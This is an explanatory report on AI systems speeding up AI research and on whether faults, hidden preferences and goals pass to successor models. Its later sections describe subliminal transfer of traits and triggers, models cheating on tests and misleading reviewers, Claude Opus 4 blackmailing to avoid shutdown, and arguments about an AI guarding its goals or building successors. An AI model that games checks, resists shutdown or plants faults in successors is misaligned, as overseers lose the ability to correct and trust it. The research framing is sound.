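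Anthropic gives a clear example of AI doing work that would not otherwise have been done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same, but the fixes did not save four years of labor, because no one would have made them without AI.

Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) considered a staff survey in one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports to be little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging such gains. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with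 AI tools but believed they were working faster. Technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

### Speed on a set task, and judgement

Anthropic's test of how much a model can speed up training code gives more reliable numbers, because the task stays the same from model to model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic now trains its models 52 times faster.

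Anthropic has also let agents run a whole project, on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. It scored solutions from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

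Choosing what to do next is harder to test. From records of its researchers working with Claude, Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher was about to make a poor choice. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. These results are consistent with the experiments in which agents handled the engineering of a research project well but showed poor judgement.

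### The work that Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's ratings from 0 to 5. At level 3, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, Claude "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads" the task and a person only supervises. At level 5 no human is involved.

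In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to do the rating. If those models give Claude too much credit, the figure is too high. An October article from Epoch AI on whether AI can automate AI research yet is subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". A constant bias would not explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, but the bias might have changed if staff changed how they wrote about Claude's work.

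Even an accurate share would not measure how much faster research goes. If the tasks Claude leads used to take 26% of all research time and now took none, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, assuming nothing else changed. A larger speedup would also require faster progress on the work that people still direct closely.

At any one time in August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. In one week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power for AI research, and about 12% of the portion that went to AI systems doing research themselves. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, but according to Globaia, Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached any conclusions.

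### OpenAI's "research intern"

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an automated research intern. Such an intern carries out tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had worked less than the people did. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth of users used more than $7,000. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach still adds a day to the total.

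OpenAI also found that the agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An intern who needs occasional help is still useful, and OpenAI's definition allows for human direction. But an AI system working without people would need to complete many such tasks in a row.

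Using the same data, Naam estimated that OpenAI's agents could maintain an 80% success rate without help only on tasks that take a person up to about 15 minutes. This limit showed no clear improvement by July. On tasks shorter than 15 minutes, the agents succeeded alone only 86% of the time. On METR's programming benchmark, by contrast, Mythos Preview had an 80% success rate on tasks that take people three hours.

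Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks are different. A researcher may also step in to save time when the agent would eventually have succeeded, and Naam's method counts that as a failure. These differences could explain part of the gap, though probably not all of it. Real research tasks have vague goals and unfamiliar code, and benchmarks leave most of that out.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

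METR studied Anthropic at the company's invitation from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It interviewed staff and had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, came out on 5 November.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought the true speedup on well-specified tasks could be by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

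METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered this number very uncertain. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. AI contributed mostly by assisting researchers, and METR saw only some signs that agents working alone would soon matter more.

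Anthropic's own estimates had also been rising. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites a speedup of at least 1.5x from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7x from the later card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz concedes that, from the released models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump, with Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore depends on models that outsiders can't test.

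Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased the result.

METR also gave reasons why its figure might be too high. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models learn those tasks fastest. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration is a return to normal. METR saw no shortage of algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, but its view on this had changed several times during the study and it had no confidence in that conclusion.

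Readers can't check most of this because of Anthropic's redactions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but said he thought they were the right decision. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. METR takes no payment for its work, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, which gave it a reason to look successful.

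METR's estimate is still the best available because no other outside group has seen comparable data. But it covers only one company, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI or Google has sped up by the same amount.

### Twelve times the output, twice the progress

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees with access to the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, employees using Mythos 5 had reported about half that. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers.

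Even if people's output did rise twelvefold, the pace of research might only double. Ho and Whitfill estimate that labour makes up about a third of the input to AI research and computing power the rest. In their simplest model, multiplying labour by 12 without adding chips multiplies total research effort by the cube root of 12, or about 2.3. This is close to METR's figure, but the match may be a coincidence because the poll was so rough.

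Computing power is scarce even with tens of thousands of agents at work. In August, researchers at OpenAI were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but they also had many more chips. That month, OpenAI imposed new security restrictions on its Astra models, and within a week the computing power used for their reinforcement learning fell by 59%. Researchers gave most of the freed chips to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. If chips had been plentiful, many of the freed ones would probably have stayed idle.

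People are the other limit on the speedup. Anthropic found that once Claude was writing most of the code, human review became a bottleneck. Claude now checks every proposed change before it is merged, and Anthropic estimates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The checks make review less of a bottleneck, but engineers who rely on them may understand less of the code. Anthropic's staff also have far more ideas and new projects than they can pursue, so someone has to choose among them.

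Speeding up a single step can also produce a smaller overall gain simply because the step is a small part of the whole process, as was the calculation that AlphaEvolve sped up in Gemini's training.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

The doubled pace doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating by itself, because Anthropic was also adding people and chips as its progress sped up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Cunningham and colleagues published two months before METR's report, examines whether progress would continue to accelerate if those inputs stopped growing.

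More capable models make research more productive, which helps produce still more capable models. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this effect must be for the loop to sustain itself. They assume that doubling research effort eventually doubles software efficiency, because research inputs and software efficiency have each roughly tripled every year. Across past models, each doubling of software efficiency corresponds to about 4.5 more points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A gain of 4.5 points must therefore at least double research effort, which requires each point to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so it would meet the condition if switching to it made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

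One estimate of the gain compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If engineers now produce four times as much, as Anthropic's March poll suggested, productivity has risen by about 9% per point. Doubling software efficiency would then raise research effort by only about 50%, and the acceleration would fade without more people or chips.

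The fourfold figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that research effort grows less than people's output, because research depends on other inputs besides labour. If labour counts for a third, a fourfold gain in output raises research effort only about 1.6 times. Spread over 16 points, that is 3% a point, and the loop would have to be about five times stronger to sustain itself. If output had only doubled, which is the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, the loop would have to be about eleven times stronger.

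Naam similarly estimates that the loop needs to be five to ten times stronger. He expects progress to be very rapid by the standards of almost any other technology, but he expects no explosion without a major conceptual breakthrough. He also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

Other assumptions make the loop look stronger. Cunningham and colleagues used an estimate that software efficiency triples every year, but that estimate covers only pre-training. They also cite a 2026 Epoch AI estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when post-training and everything else are included. If research inputs still only tripled each year, each doubling of effort would bring about two doublings of efficiency, and a gain of 7% per index point would be enough. The gain from Anthropic's poll was 9%. But research inputs may have more than tripled.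 In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

The published data on balance suggest that the feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI can't yet sustain itself, but a different choice of inputs reverses that conclusion. The estimates also average over a period in which AI went from barely helping to helping a great deal, so the gain from the latest models may be well above the average. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain to keep rising.

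They also consider a loop that sustains itself only for some kinds of work. AI might improve rapidly at tasks with a clear score, including many parts of AI research, and much more slowly at others. Scores on an index of such tasks would then rise quickly while the wider economy changed little. Early on, METR's result would look much the same in this case as in a general acceleration, because it also measures progress on well-specified tasks.

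### Data that companies could publish

No outside organisation publishes regular figures on how much AI speeds up research at any frontier company. METR's study covers one company at one time. Anthropic's and OpenAI's own figures are no substitute, because each company chooses what to count. One reports the share of work "led" by AI and the other reports agent-workdays, so their figures can't be compared.

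Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom work at METR, most want companies to disclose how quickly their software efficiency is growing, how much of their research budget goes to staff, experiments and running AI agents, and what share of their technical advances AI produces. Even OpenAI's hundredfold increase in spending on agents for research is hard to interpret because there is no public data on such spending, and the starting share could have been tiny.

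Some of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. A company could ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the staff alone would hardly help, automated researchers will not help much either until there are more chips. A better but harder method would be to give a newer model to randomly chosen researchers while the others keep the old one, and compare how much research each group completes. This experiment would directly measure the gain per index point, which Cunningham and colleagues had to infer from a poll.

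## Whether flaws pass from one system to the next

The more AI research AI systems do, the more chances there are for their faults to get into the next model. These could be mistaken beliefs, habits such as cheating on tests, or unintended goals. If an AI system makes a mistake in payroll software, that software won't go on to build anything, but a flawed model might help build the model after it.

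### Four routes into a successor

A builder can influence its successor by writing training data, grading outputs, working on the code and giving research advice. An OpenAI threat model that Mowshowitz quotes lists much the same routes as ways a model could corrupt later research, but a builder can also pass on a flaw by accident through any of them.

A successor can pick up a fault from its training data because it learns to imitate the examples. If the builder has wrongly learned that two drugs are safe together, the practice conversations it writes will repeat the error. Developers can delete the examples they notice are wrong, but some traits pass through data that shows no sign of them.

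A grader that slightly prefers flattering answers will reward flattery thousands of times, even if it has no goal. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) adds that if developers update a grader using outputs it selected earlier, its blind spots may get worse with each round. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested a very detailed kind of grading on small language models. A "student" model wrote continuations of ordinary documents, and a "teacher" model that had learned to prefer bears gave its own probabilities for each next word. The student came to prefer bears too, although the researchers had screened out text that mentioned bears. Leaving animal names out of the probabilities greatly weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. Most graders give one score for a whole answer, which carries far less information, so they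 may pass on less.

Code can contain an ordinary bug, such as one that skips a batch of safety examples, or a deliberate change that looks like a bug. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a mistake a person would be unlikely to make. A research agent writes a test for scheming (secretly pursuing a hidden goal) and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model under test may see the name and behave differently than it would outside a test. Code is still the easiest route to inspect because a reviewer can read it and run it again, though people now read less of it.

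Bowkis and colleagues of the UK's AI Security Institute are mainly concerned with research advice. They imagine a series of agents, each of which helps people estimate how likely the next one is to be scheming. If the estimate is low enough, people deploy the next agent, which then helps assess its own successor. The estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage anything. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice, and agents that share weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes.

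Suppose a company runs five safety tests, each with a 10% chance of missing a certain fault. The chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000 if the tests fail independently, but could be as high as one in ten if one agent designed them all and they share a blind spot. Someone who read the five reports separately would find nothing wrong with any of them.

In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but here they may be exposed by the release of a misaligned system. The argument applies best to questions that no test can settle directly.

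### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a trait from data with no visible trace of it. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. Their basic experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love owls.
2. They have it continue thousands of lists of numbers, and discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
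3. They train a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues also train a control student on numbers from a model that had no such instruction. The student trained on the owl-prompted model's numbers names owls more often than the control does. They get similar results when the teacher writes computer code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers, and when the trait is misalignment instead of a favourite animal.

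Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* and found that the effect can be very large. They generated 30,000 lists from each teacher and trained the students on 10,000 that passed the filter. With the Qwen model, the control student named Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%. A simple statistical classifier could barely tell a teacher's lists from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so a developer who looked through the data would probably see nothing unusual.

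The effect was also inconsistent. Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teacher models that favored them. Lists of chess moves transmitted preferences less well than numbers did. The Ministral model picked up almost no preferences, and nobody yet knows why.

A toy model with two adjustable weights, both starting at zero, helps explain how a student can pick up a liking for owls from a teacher's numbers. The model's liking for owls equals the first weight, and the numbers it writes depend on the sum of both weights. Raising the first weight to 1 creates the teacher and also changes its numbers. A student that starts with both weights at zero and learns to write the same numbers will raise each weight to one half, because both contribute equally to the sum. The student then likes owls half as much as the teacher, though it has seen only numbers.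 If the student had a different history, its liking for owls might depend on a third weight that doesn't affect its numbers, and it wouldn't pick up the teacher's liking.

Traits more worrying than a favourite animal can pass on in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher model that always tried to cheat at a chess game, for example by overwriting the position on the board. They then trained student models to match the teacher's output probabilities on lists of numbers. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model without this training. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student saw neither names nor French in training, but answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. A company that tested this student only on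 men's names would not find the fault.

Skills can also pass from one model to another. One student model's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 60% after it trained on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions. Dubiński and colleagues found that all these effects were sensitive to the training method and that no student matched its teacher.

### Models with different starting points

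In the original experiments, a preference passed between models built on the same base but not, for example, from GPT‑4.1 to a Qwen model. Tang and colleagues have since found that a preference can pass between models without a shared starting point, but much less readily. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97% of the students showed a stronger preference than any control student, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two started from different random weights and received their training text in a different order, 19% of the students exceeded every control, and the typical gain was less than one point.

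*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the weaker transfer to model-specific parts of the signal. However, text can carry more than numbers can, and other researchers have used ordinary prose to pass preferences between different model families, even after filtering out references to those preferences. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment transfer was highest when the teacher's own model family wrote the training data, but remained substantial when another family did.

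How developers train the student also matters. Nief, Fu and colleagues argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the effect is a fragile product of LoRA, a low-compute training method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues dispute this because the preference still passed on when they trained all the weights of one small model.

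Nief and colleagues also found that the trait depended on context. One student mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers when given the standard instruction it had seen in training, but in 13% without it. This dependence makes the trait less likely to appear in use, but also easier to miss in a test. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes how a student may instead acquire a trait related to the teacher's, which a test for the teacher's own trait could also miss.

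An AI company may refine several versions of a model from one base, so its models often share a starting point. A successor trained from scratch starts from new weights, so hidden preferences of this kind would probably pass to it only weakly. A developer could reduce the risk further by taking training data from a model with a different origin. Neither precaution helps if a fault is visible in the data but nobody recognises it as a fault.

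### Cheating that spreads

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on training tasks also undermined safety-research code. This matters for successors because bad behavior learned on one kind of task had spread to work meant to make other models safe, and a model can do this damage without having any plan for its successors.

Later experiments reached different results on how far cheating spreads. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which a model could pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before any test ran. The researchers tried to prevent broader misalignment by also training models on about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as compatible with good behaviour, but the cheating still led to it.

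Qi and colleagues at Anthropic found narrower effects in August 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*. They trained a version of Claude, called "Hacker Opus", on the worst training tasks they could find. It cheated on many tests, but it still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet unless a prompt said that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

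That is more reassuring for ordinary conversations than for AI research, where much of the work is scored. An agent may have to make training code faster, raise a benchmark result or get a change past an automated reviewer. If Hacker Opus did this work, it could damage a successor just by trying to score well. For example, if it were scored on how many models passed a safety test it wrote, it might make the test easy to pass.

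### Automated researchers that remove faults

Developers often remove faults from one generation to the next. In 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of scenarios where it faced shutdown. Palat reports in *Did internet's 'evil AI' stories shape Claude’s blackmail behaviour?* that Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet stories about evil AI and claims to have removed it completely from newer models. People made that correction, but AI systems can now do some of this work.

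In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to correct, including deception, flattery, invented facts and cheating. Most of the work used open models with 2 to 7 billion weights. For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods and testing them, and they shared their results. Each method had about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and a method failed if it significantly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

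The agents reduced all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on a test they had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. However, the agents had an advantage because they could try about 150 methods and learn from the results, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing how well they worked.

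A further experiment came closer to building a successor. Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It could write training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 examples, it raised the model's safety score to 65%, close to the 72% of the version Anthropic released. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covered only the ten faults Sonnet was trying to correct.

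These results are good evidence that an AI builder can remove a fault that someone has already identified and can measure, but not that it can find a fault nobody has thought to test for. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could bring the old behaviour back. The agents were correcting other models' faults, and an agent with the same fault as its successor might not recognise it, or might write training data that reinforces it.

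The agents sometimes cheated as well. A monitoring system flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer. None of the 39 was among the successes that Chen and colleagues reported. The reviewer and the system that confirmed the cheating both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so they may have missed cheating that this model tends to overlook.

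### Whether faults fade or build up

Whether faults grow or shrink over many generations depends on how often a builder passes them to its successor and how often checks catch them. Nobody has measured these rates at an AI company, so the numbers here are invented. If a builder passes on any given fault 90% of the time, and checks catch half of the successor's faults, the fault has a 45% chance of reaching each new generation and about a 2% chance of still being there after five.

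New faults also appear. If each generation adds ten of its own before the checks, the number that remain after the checks will eventually settle at about nine. Weaker checks let far more accumulate:

| Share of faults that checks catch | Chance that one fault lasts five generations | Faults remaining in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Less than 0.001% | About 1 |
| 50% | About 2% | About 9 |
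| 10% | About 35% | About 47 |

In this version the total always levels off, because a fault can only persist or disappear. But one fault can cause several others. A grader that rewards confident guessing could train its successor to guess in medicine, law and programming. If each fault leads on average to 1.5 faults in the successor, and checks catch half of them, 100 faults become 75 and the total keeps falling. If checks catch a fifth, 100 become 120 and the total keeps rising. The total grows when each fault leads on average to more than one uncaught fault in the successor, and Burtsev's reproduction number has the same threshold of one for gains in research ability.

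Faults that weaken the checks are worse still. Suppose the share of faults that the checks catch falls from a half to a quarter, then an eighth, then a sixteenth, as each model grades the next. An initial 100 faults would become 75, then 84, 111 and 156. A company that looked only at the first step would conclude that the number of faults was falling.

Experiments without any checks suggest that most accidental traits fade or hold steady. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extended the owl experiment to ten generations. Each model started as a fresh copy of the same base model and trained on numbers from the one before. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. Its student did so in 56% of answers, and the rate then fell slowly to 21% by the tenth generation. The researchers ran only three such chains on one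 small model, and they chose two of the three teachers because most of their output passed the filter, so the rates may not be typical.

The trait also persisted when it was not visible in the model's answers. When Vo and colleagues removed the model's standard instruction, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activity was still shifted in the teacher's direction. When they added that shift to an untouched copy of the base model, the copy mentioned owls in about 19% of its answers. Checks that look only at behaviour may therefore miss more faults than a developer believes.

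Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether a trait grows stronger when new models are repeatedly trained on the previous ones' writing. They gave the first models one of seven traits, such as flattery or superstitious optimism. When the models wrote free-form documents, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials. When a trait did grow, the writing usually became less coherent, which a company would notice. One superstitiously optimistic model ended up writing almost nothing but lucky emojis.

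Traits grew reliably in only one set-up, in which the researchers kept training the same model to prefer its latest answers to the original model's. The growth mostly disappeared when each round started again from the original model. Developers could therefore limit inherited faults by returning to a clean base model more often, though they would lose some of the time saved by improving one model continuously.

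None of the models in these chains was trying to preserve its trait. A misaligned builder could choose a fault that the checks tend to miss, put it into both the data and the code, and adjust the tests so that the next model passes. That fault might last much longer than an accidental one. But a builder would do this only if its goals depended on what its successors were like.

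## Whether an AI would want to build a more capable successor

An AI system would build a successor on its own initiative only if doing so served its goals. Most forecasts of AI risk have assumed that it would, because a more capable system is better at achieving almost any goal. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues the opposite in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), on the grounds that a more capable system with different goals would endanger the AI that built it, just as it would endanger people. In this debate, an AI "wants" an outcome if it chooses actions likely to bring that outcome about, whether or not it feels anything.

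### Why almost any goal favours improvement

The classic argument comes from Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*. Omohundro's example is a robot that cares only about chess:

1. The robot has a goal and takes the actions it expects to achieve it best.
2. One thing it can do is change its own software or hardware.
3. A change that helps it learn or reason better will improve every game it plays from then on.
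4. The same is true of almost any other goal, so almost any sufficiently capable system has a reason to improve itself.

Omohundro called such tendencies "drives" and said systems would have them unless designers explicitly counteracted them. He doubted that simple barriers would work. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he imagined that a system given an aversion to changing its own code might build a separate program to do the computations it can't do itself. So even a system that never modifies itself could have a reason to build something like a successor.

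Bostrom made a more cautious version of the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and developed it further in *Superintelligence*. More intelligence usually helps an agent reach its goals, but gaining it takes time and resources, and an agent with good advisers may not need it. His example of intelligence becoming less useful is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. He expected an agent to value greater intelligence very highly at least when its goals are more or less unlimited and it could become the first superintelligence, and neither condition holds for an AI system booking a flight.

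*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents a recent version of the argument without most of these qualifications. It claims that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, though not necessarily in ways people would like.

Omohundro and Bostrom recognised that an agent also has a reason to keep its present goals. If a modification made the chess robot care about draughts instead, it would play draughts, which would be a disaster by its current standards. Omohundro therefore expected such systems to study themselves carefully before changing anything. An AI that can't tell whether a change will preserve its goals has reasons both for and against making it.

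### Salib's paper-clip makers

Salib argues that an AI's reason not to build a more capable successor will usually outweigh its reason to build one. In his example, an AI that makes paper clips builds a more capable AI to collect steel, and the new system starts dismantling the hardware its maker runs on. Training the successor to make paper clips too would not remove the conflict if each system's score counts only the clips it makes itself, because the two would compete for the same metal.

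A shared score would not solve the problem either, because a system can learn to pursue something other than what its training rewards. The first AI might have learned to value bending metal, since bending always led to paper clips in training. Its successor might discover that casting is faster and learn to value casting instead. The first AI would then regard its successor as a failure, even though the successor made more paper clips.

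Salib cites an experiment in which something similar happened. Researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where each chest needed a key and keys were scarce. They then moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests. The AI collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. Salib's first AI also could not simply copy its bending goal into its successor, because that goal is spread across billions of weights that nobody knows how to read.

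The argument needs three premises:

1. The AI cares about its goals or its survival.
2. It recognises that a more capable successor might threaten them.
3. It can't make sure that the successor will share its goals.

Salib thinks an AI will recognise the danger of building a more capable successor before it is able to build one, because most people understand the danger but very few can do advanced AI research. He expects alignment to come last, since there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system than to build one with the right goals. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability until AIs or people solve alignment, at least if the AIs have any influence over it.

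The order has held so far. GPT‑4 could explain the danger but was not very good at AI research. Models in 2026 do much of that research, and alignment remains unsolved. But models have not held back progress as Salib's argument would suggest.

### When the gamble pays

An AI that is uncertain about a successor's goals may still have reason to build one. Suppose an AI wants to maximize the expected number of paper clips, and expects to make 100 million without a successor. A successor would make 300 million if it shared the AI's goal, but otherwise it would take the AI's resources and make none. If the chance of shared goals is 25%, building the successor yields 75 million clips on average, so the AI should not build it. It should build only if the chance is above one in three, because a third of 300 million is the 100 million it already expects.

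The answer changes with the size of the gain and with what happens if the AI does nothing:

| Situation | Clips if it holds back | Average if it builds at a 25% chance | Chance needed to justify building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor would make 300 million | 100 million | 75 million | 33% |
| Successor would make 1 billion | 100 million | 250 million | 10% |
| AI wants no more than 110 million | 100 million | 27.5 million | 91% |
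| Successor would make 300 million, but a rival has a 60% chance of taking everything if the AI waits | 40 million | 75 million | 13% |

The AI is equally unsure of its successor in all four cases, but it should still build one in two of them. Salib's argument is strongest for an AI with limited goals, which has little to gain from a successor, and weakest for the kind of AI Bostrom worried about, whose goals have no limit and whose successor could achieve vastly more.

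The AI could also work on alignment before building a successor. If it could raise the chance that the successor shares its goals from 25% to 60%, the average outcome in the billion-clip case would rise from 250 million clips to 600 million. Even an AI that would gain by building at once might therefore prefer to wait, as Salib predicts.

An AI with a rival has more to lose by waiting. The last row assumes that building a successor protects the AI from the rival, which turns a bad gamble into a good one. Salib replies that AIs may be better than people at avoiding such races. They could show one another their code, and exact copies could partly predict one another's actions. At first, very few AIs might be able to build successors. But, as Salib acknowledges, reading a neural network's code and weights doesn't yet reveal its plans. People would also probably keep building new systems whatever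 the AIs agreed.

Companies tend to stop running old models once they have better ones, which Salib sees as another reason for an AI to hinder new models. But an AI that expects to be retired whatever it does gains little by hindering them, so it may do better to help build the next model if that gives it even a small chance of passing on its goals.

### Can an AI keep its goals while improving?

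An AI might avoid the risk of building a successor with different goals by improving itself without changing its own. *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* treats "hard" self-improvement as free of the alignment problem, since the system keeps its memories and goals. That is true by definition, but an AI would still need a way to improve itself while keeping its goals. Salib points out that a model that retrains itself on new data could end up with different goals, just as a separate successor could.

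Some improvements hardly affect an AI's goals. Salib accepts that running on faster hardware is relatively safe for an AI, though he thinks it might have to build a chip factory, which people would probably notice. Faster code doesn't require a factory and can leave the AI's weights unchanged. Ord's "labour explosion" relies on this kind of efficiency gain, so an AI's fear of a misaligned successor would not necessarily prevent a rapid acceleration.

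Salib objects that copies may become competitors if each one cares only about its own actions. Large groups can also drift from their members' goals, as corporations and governments do. An AI could reduce both risks by giving each copy a short task and then deleting the copy. It would then have many more researchers to work on the harder problem of aligning a successor.

An AI may also find alignment easier than people do, because its goals, unlike theirs, are stored in a neural network, and it can write training data that carries its traits. In the owl experiments, models passed on preferences through lists of numbers without anyone finding those preferences in the weights. This weakens Salib's point that an AI can't copy what it can't read. But the method works poorly between models with different starting weights, so it wouldn't give an AI much confidence in a successor trained from scratch.

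Salib argues that easy alignment would be good news, because people could solve it too. This doesn't follow if the easy method only copies goals from one network to another. An AI with harmful goals could then build a more capable system that shares them, while people still wouldn't know how to give the first AI the right goals.

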